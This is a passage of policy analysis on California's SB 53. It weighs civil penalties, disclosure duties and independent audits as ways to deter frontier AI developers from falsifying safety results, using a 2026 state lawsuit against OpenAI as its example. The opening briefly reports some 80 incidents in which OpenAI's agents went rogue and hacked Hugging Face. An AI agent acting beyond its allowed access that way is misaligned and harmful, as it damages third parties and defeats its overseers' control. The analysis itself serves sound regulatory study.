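Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted each of the roughly 80 times OpenAI lost control of its agents, the total would be $200,000. To reach $600 million, it would have to find 240,000 violations, which is conceivable only if it counted something like each customer the company misled.

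The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices it complains about, according to the Associated Press. This could matter more for deterrence than the penalty, since SB 53 lets a developer caught after release keep its profit.

The case also shows the limits of checking by subpoena. The complaint says OpenAI answered with a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and published a detailed technical report and a separate independent one. Even if OpenAI has behaved properly, investigators spent weeks arguing over documents that an examiner with a legal right of access could have asked to see on the first day.

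Other states have also begun to investigate. In August 2026, Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI over the same attack (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). When several states investigate the same company, someone is more likely to find a false statement, although they all depend largely on the documents the company hands over.

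The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, handles false claims to investors. In March 2024 it penalized two small investment advisers for exaggerating their use of AI. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000. Such cases are easier to prove than a falsified safety result, since investigators only have to establish whether a company used the technology it advertised. They are a poor guide to what the SEC would do to a frontier developer that had raised billions of dollars with an invented score.

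### The case for light penalties and disclosure

SB 53's supporters designed it mainly to make existing voluntary practices a legal duty, rather than to catch liars. Anthropic, which backed the bill, argued that it would do this without prescribing technical methods. In a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the company warned that developers might otherwise cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. A legal minimum protects a candid developer from rivals that would prefer to publish nothing.

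A $1 million penalty may be enough to make developers publish required reports. The chance of exposure is close to 100%, because anyone can see that a report is missing. Writing the report costs much less than $1 million, and a developer with nothing to hide gains little by leaving it out. The same penalty is unlikely to deter a developer from falsifying a report, because falsification is harder to detect and the developer can gain much more from it.

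Light penalties also give developers less reason to be vague. But SB 53's good-faith exemption already deals with much of this problem, so preventing vagueness is a better reason for a low penalty on careless statements than on deliberate ones. A law could keep the exemption and still set a far higher maximum penalty for developers that knew their results were false.

Technology trade associations and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that quarterly summaries of internal risks were unnecessary and could expose secrets to criminals or foreign governments. They also objected to singling out developers by revenue, since a small company can build a dangerous model. This second objection is reasonable for falsified results, because a small developer has fewer assets and perhaps less reputation to lose. But it supports extending SB 53's penalties to smaller frontier developers rather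 than weakening them for large ones.

### The case for audits

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared unaudited safety reports to students grading their own exams. Its July analysis drew on a report by experts Newsom convened after his veto. They argued that outside evaluators are more independent than staff or contractors, and that verified disclosure would reward companies with good safety practices. A developer can also defend itself more easily against later accusations of lying if an auditor has confirmed its results.

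The main objection in 2025 was that there weren't enough qualified auditors. Commenters on the experts' draft described an immature field with few standards, in which auditors struggled to get access to the models they were supposed to evaluate. The committee replied that a legal duty would create demand for auditors, and that waiting until 2030 would give the market time to grow. That wait may have been about right for audits that can detect a determined deception, but it now looks longer than necessary for basic audits, since Brundage and colleagues thought their simplest level was already achievable in January 2026.

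Two other Californian proposals from 2025 concerned the supply of auditors. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, which would make it easier to exclude bad ones but wouldn't by itself require anyone to check a report. SB 813 proposed that private bodies approved by the state certify developers, and that certified developers get some protection from lawsuits. That would reward developers for accepting outside scrutiny, but it would also reduce what they could lose if their results were false. Offering this protection makes sense only if the certifier is good at finding falsification and a developer that lies to it loses the protection.

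Restoring the 2030 audits to SB 53 without changing the penalty cap wouldn't deter the developer in the example. An auditor who caught 40% of false results would give the state a chance to act before some of them did harm, but falsifying would still earn the developer about $120 million on average. Adopting the European maximum without audits wouldn't deter it either. With a $600 million penalty and only a one-in-twenty chance of a tip, it would still gain an average of $160 million. With both changes, it would lose an average of $120 million by falsifying.
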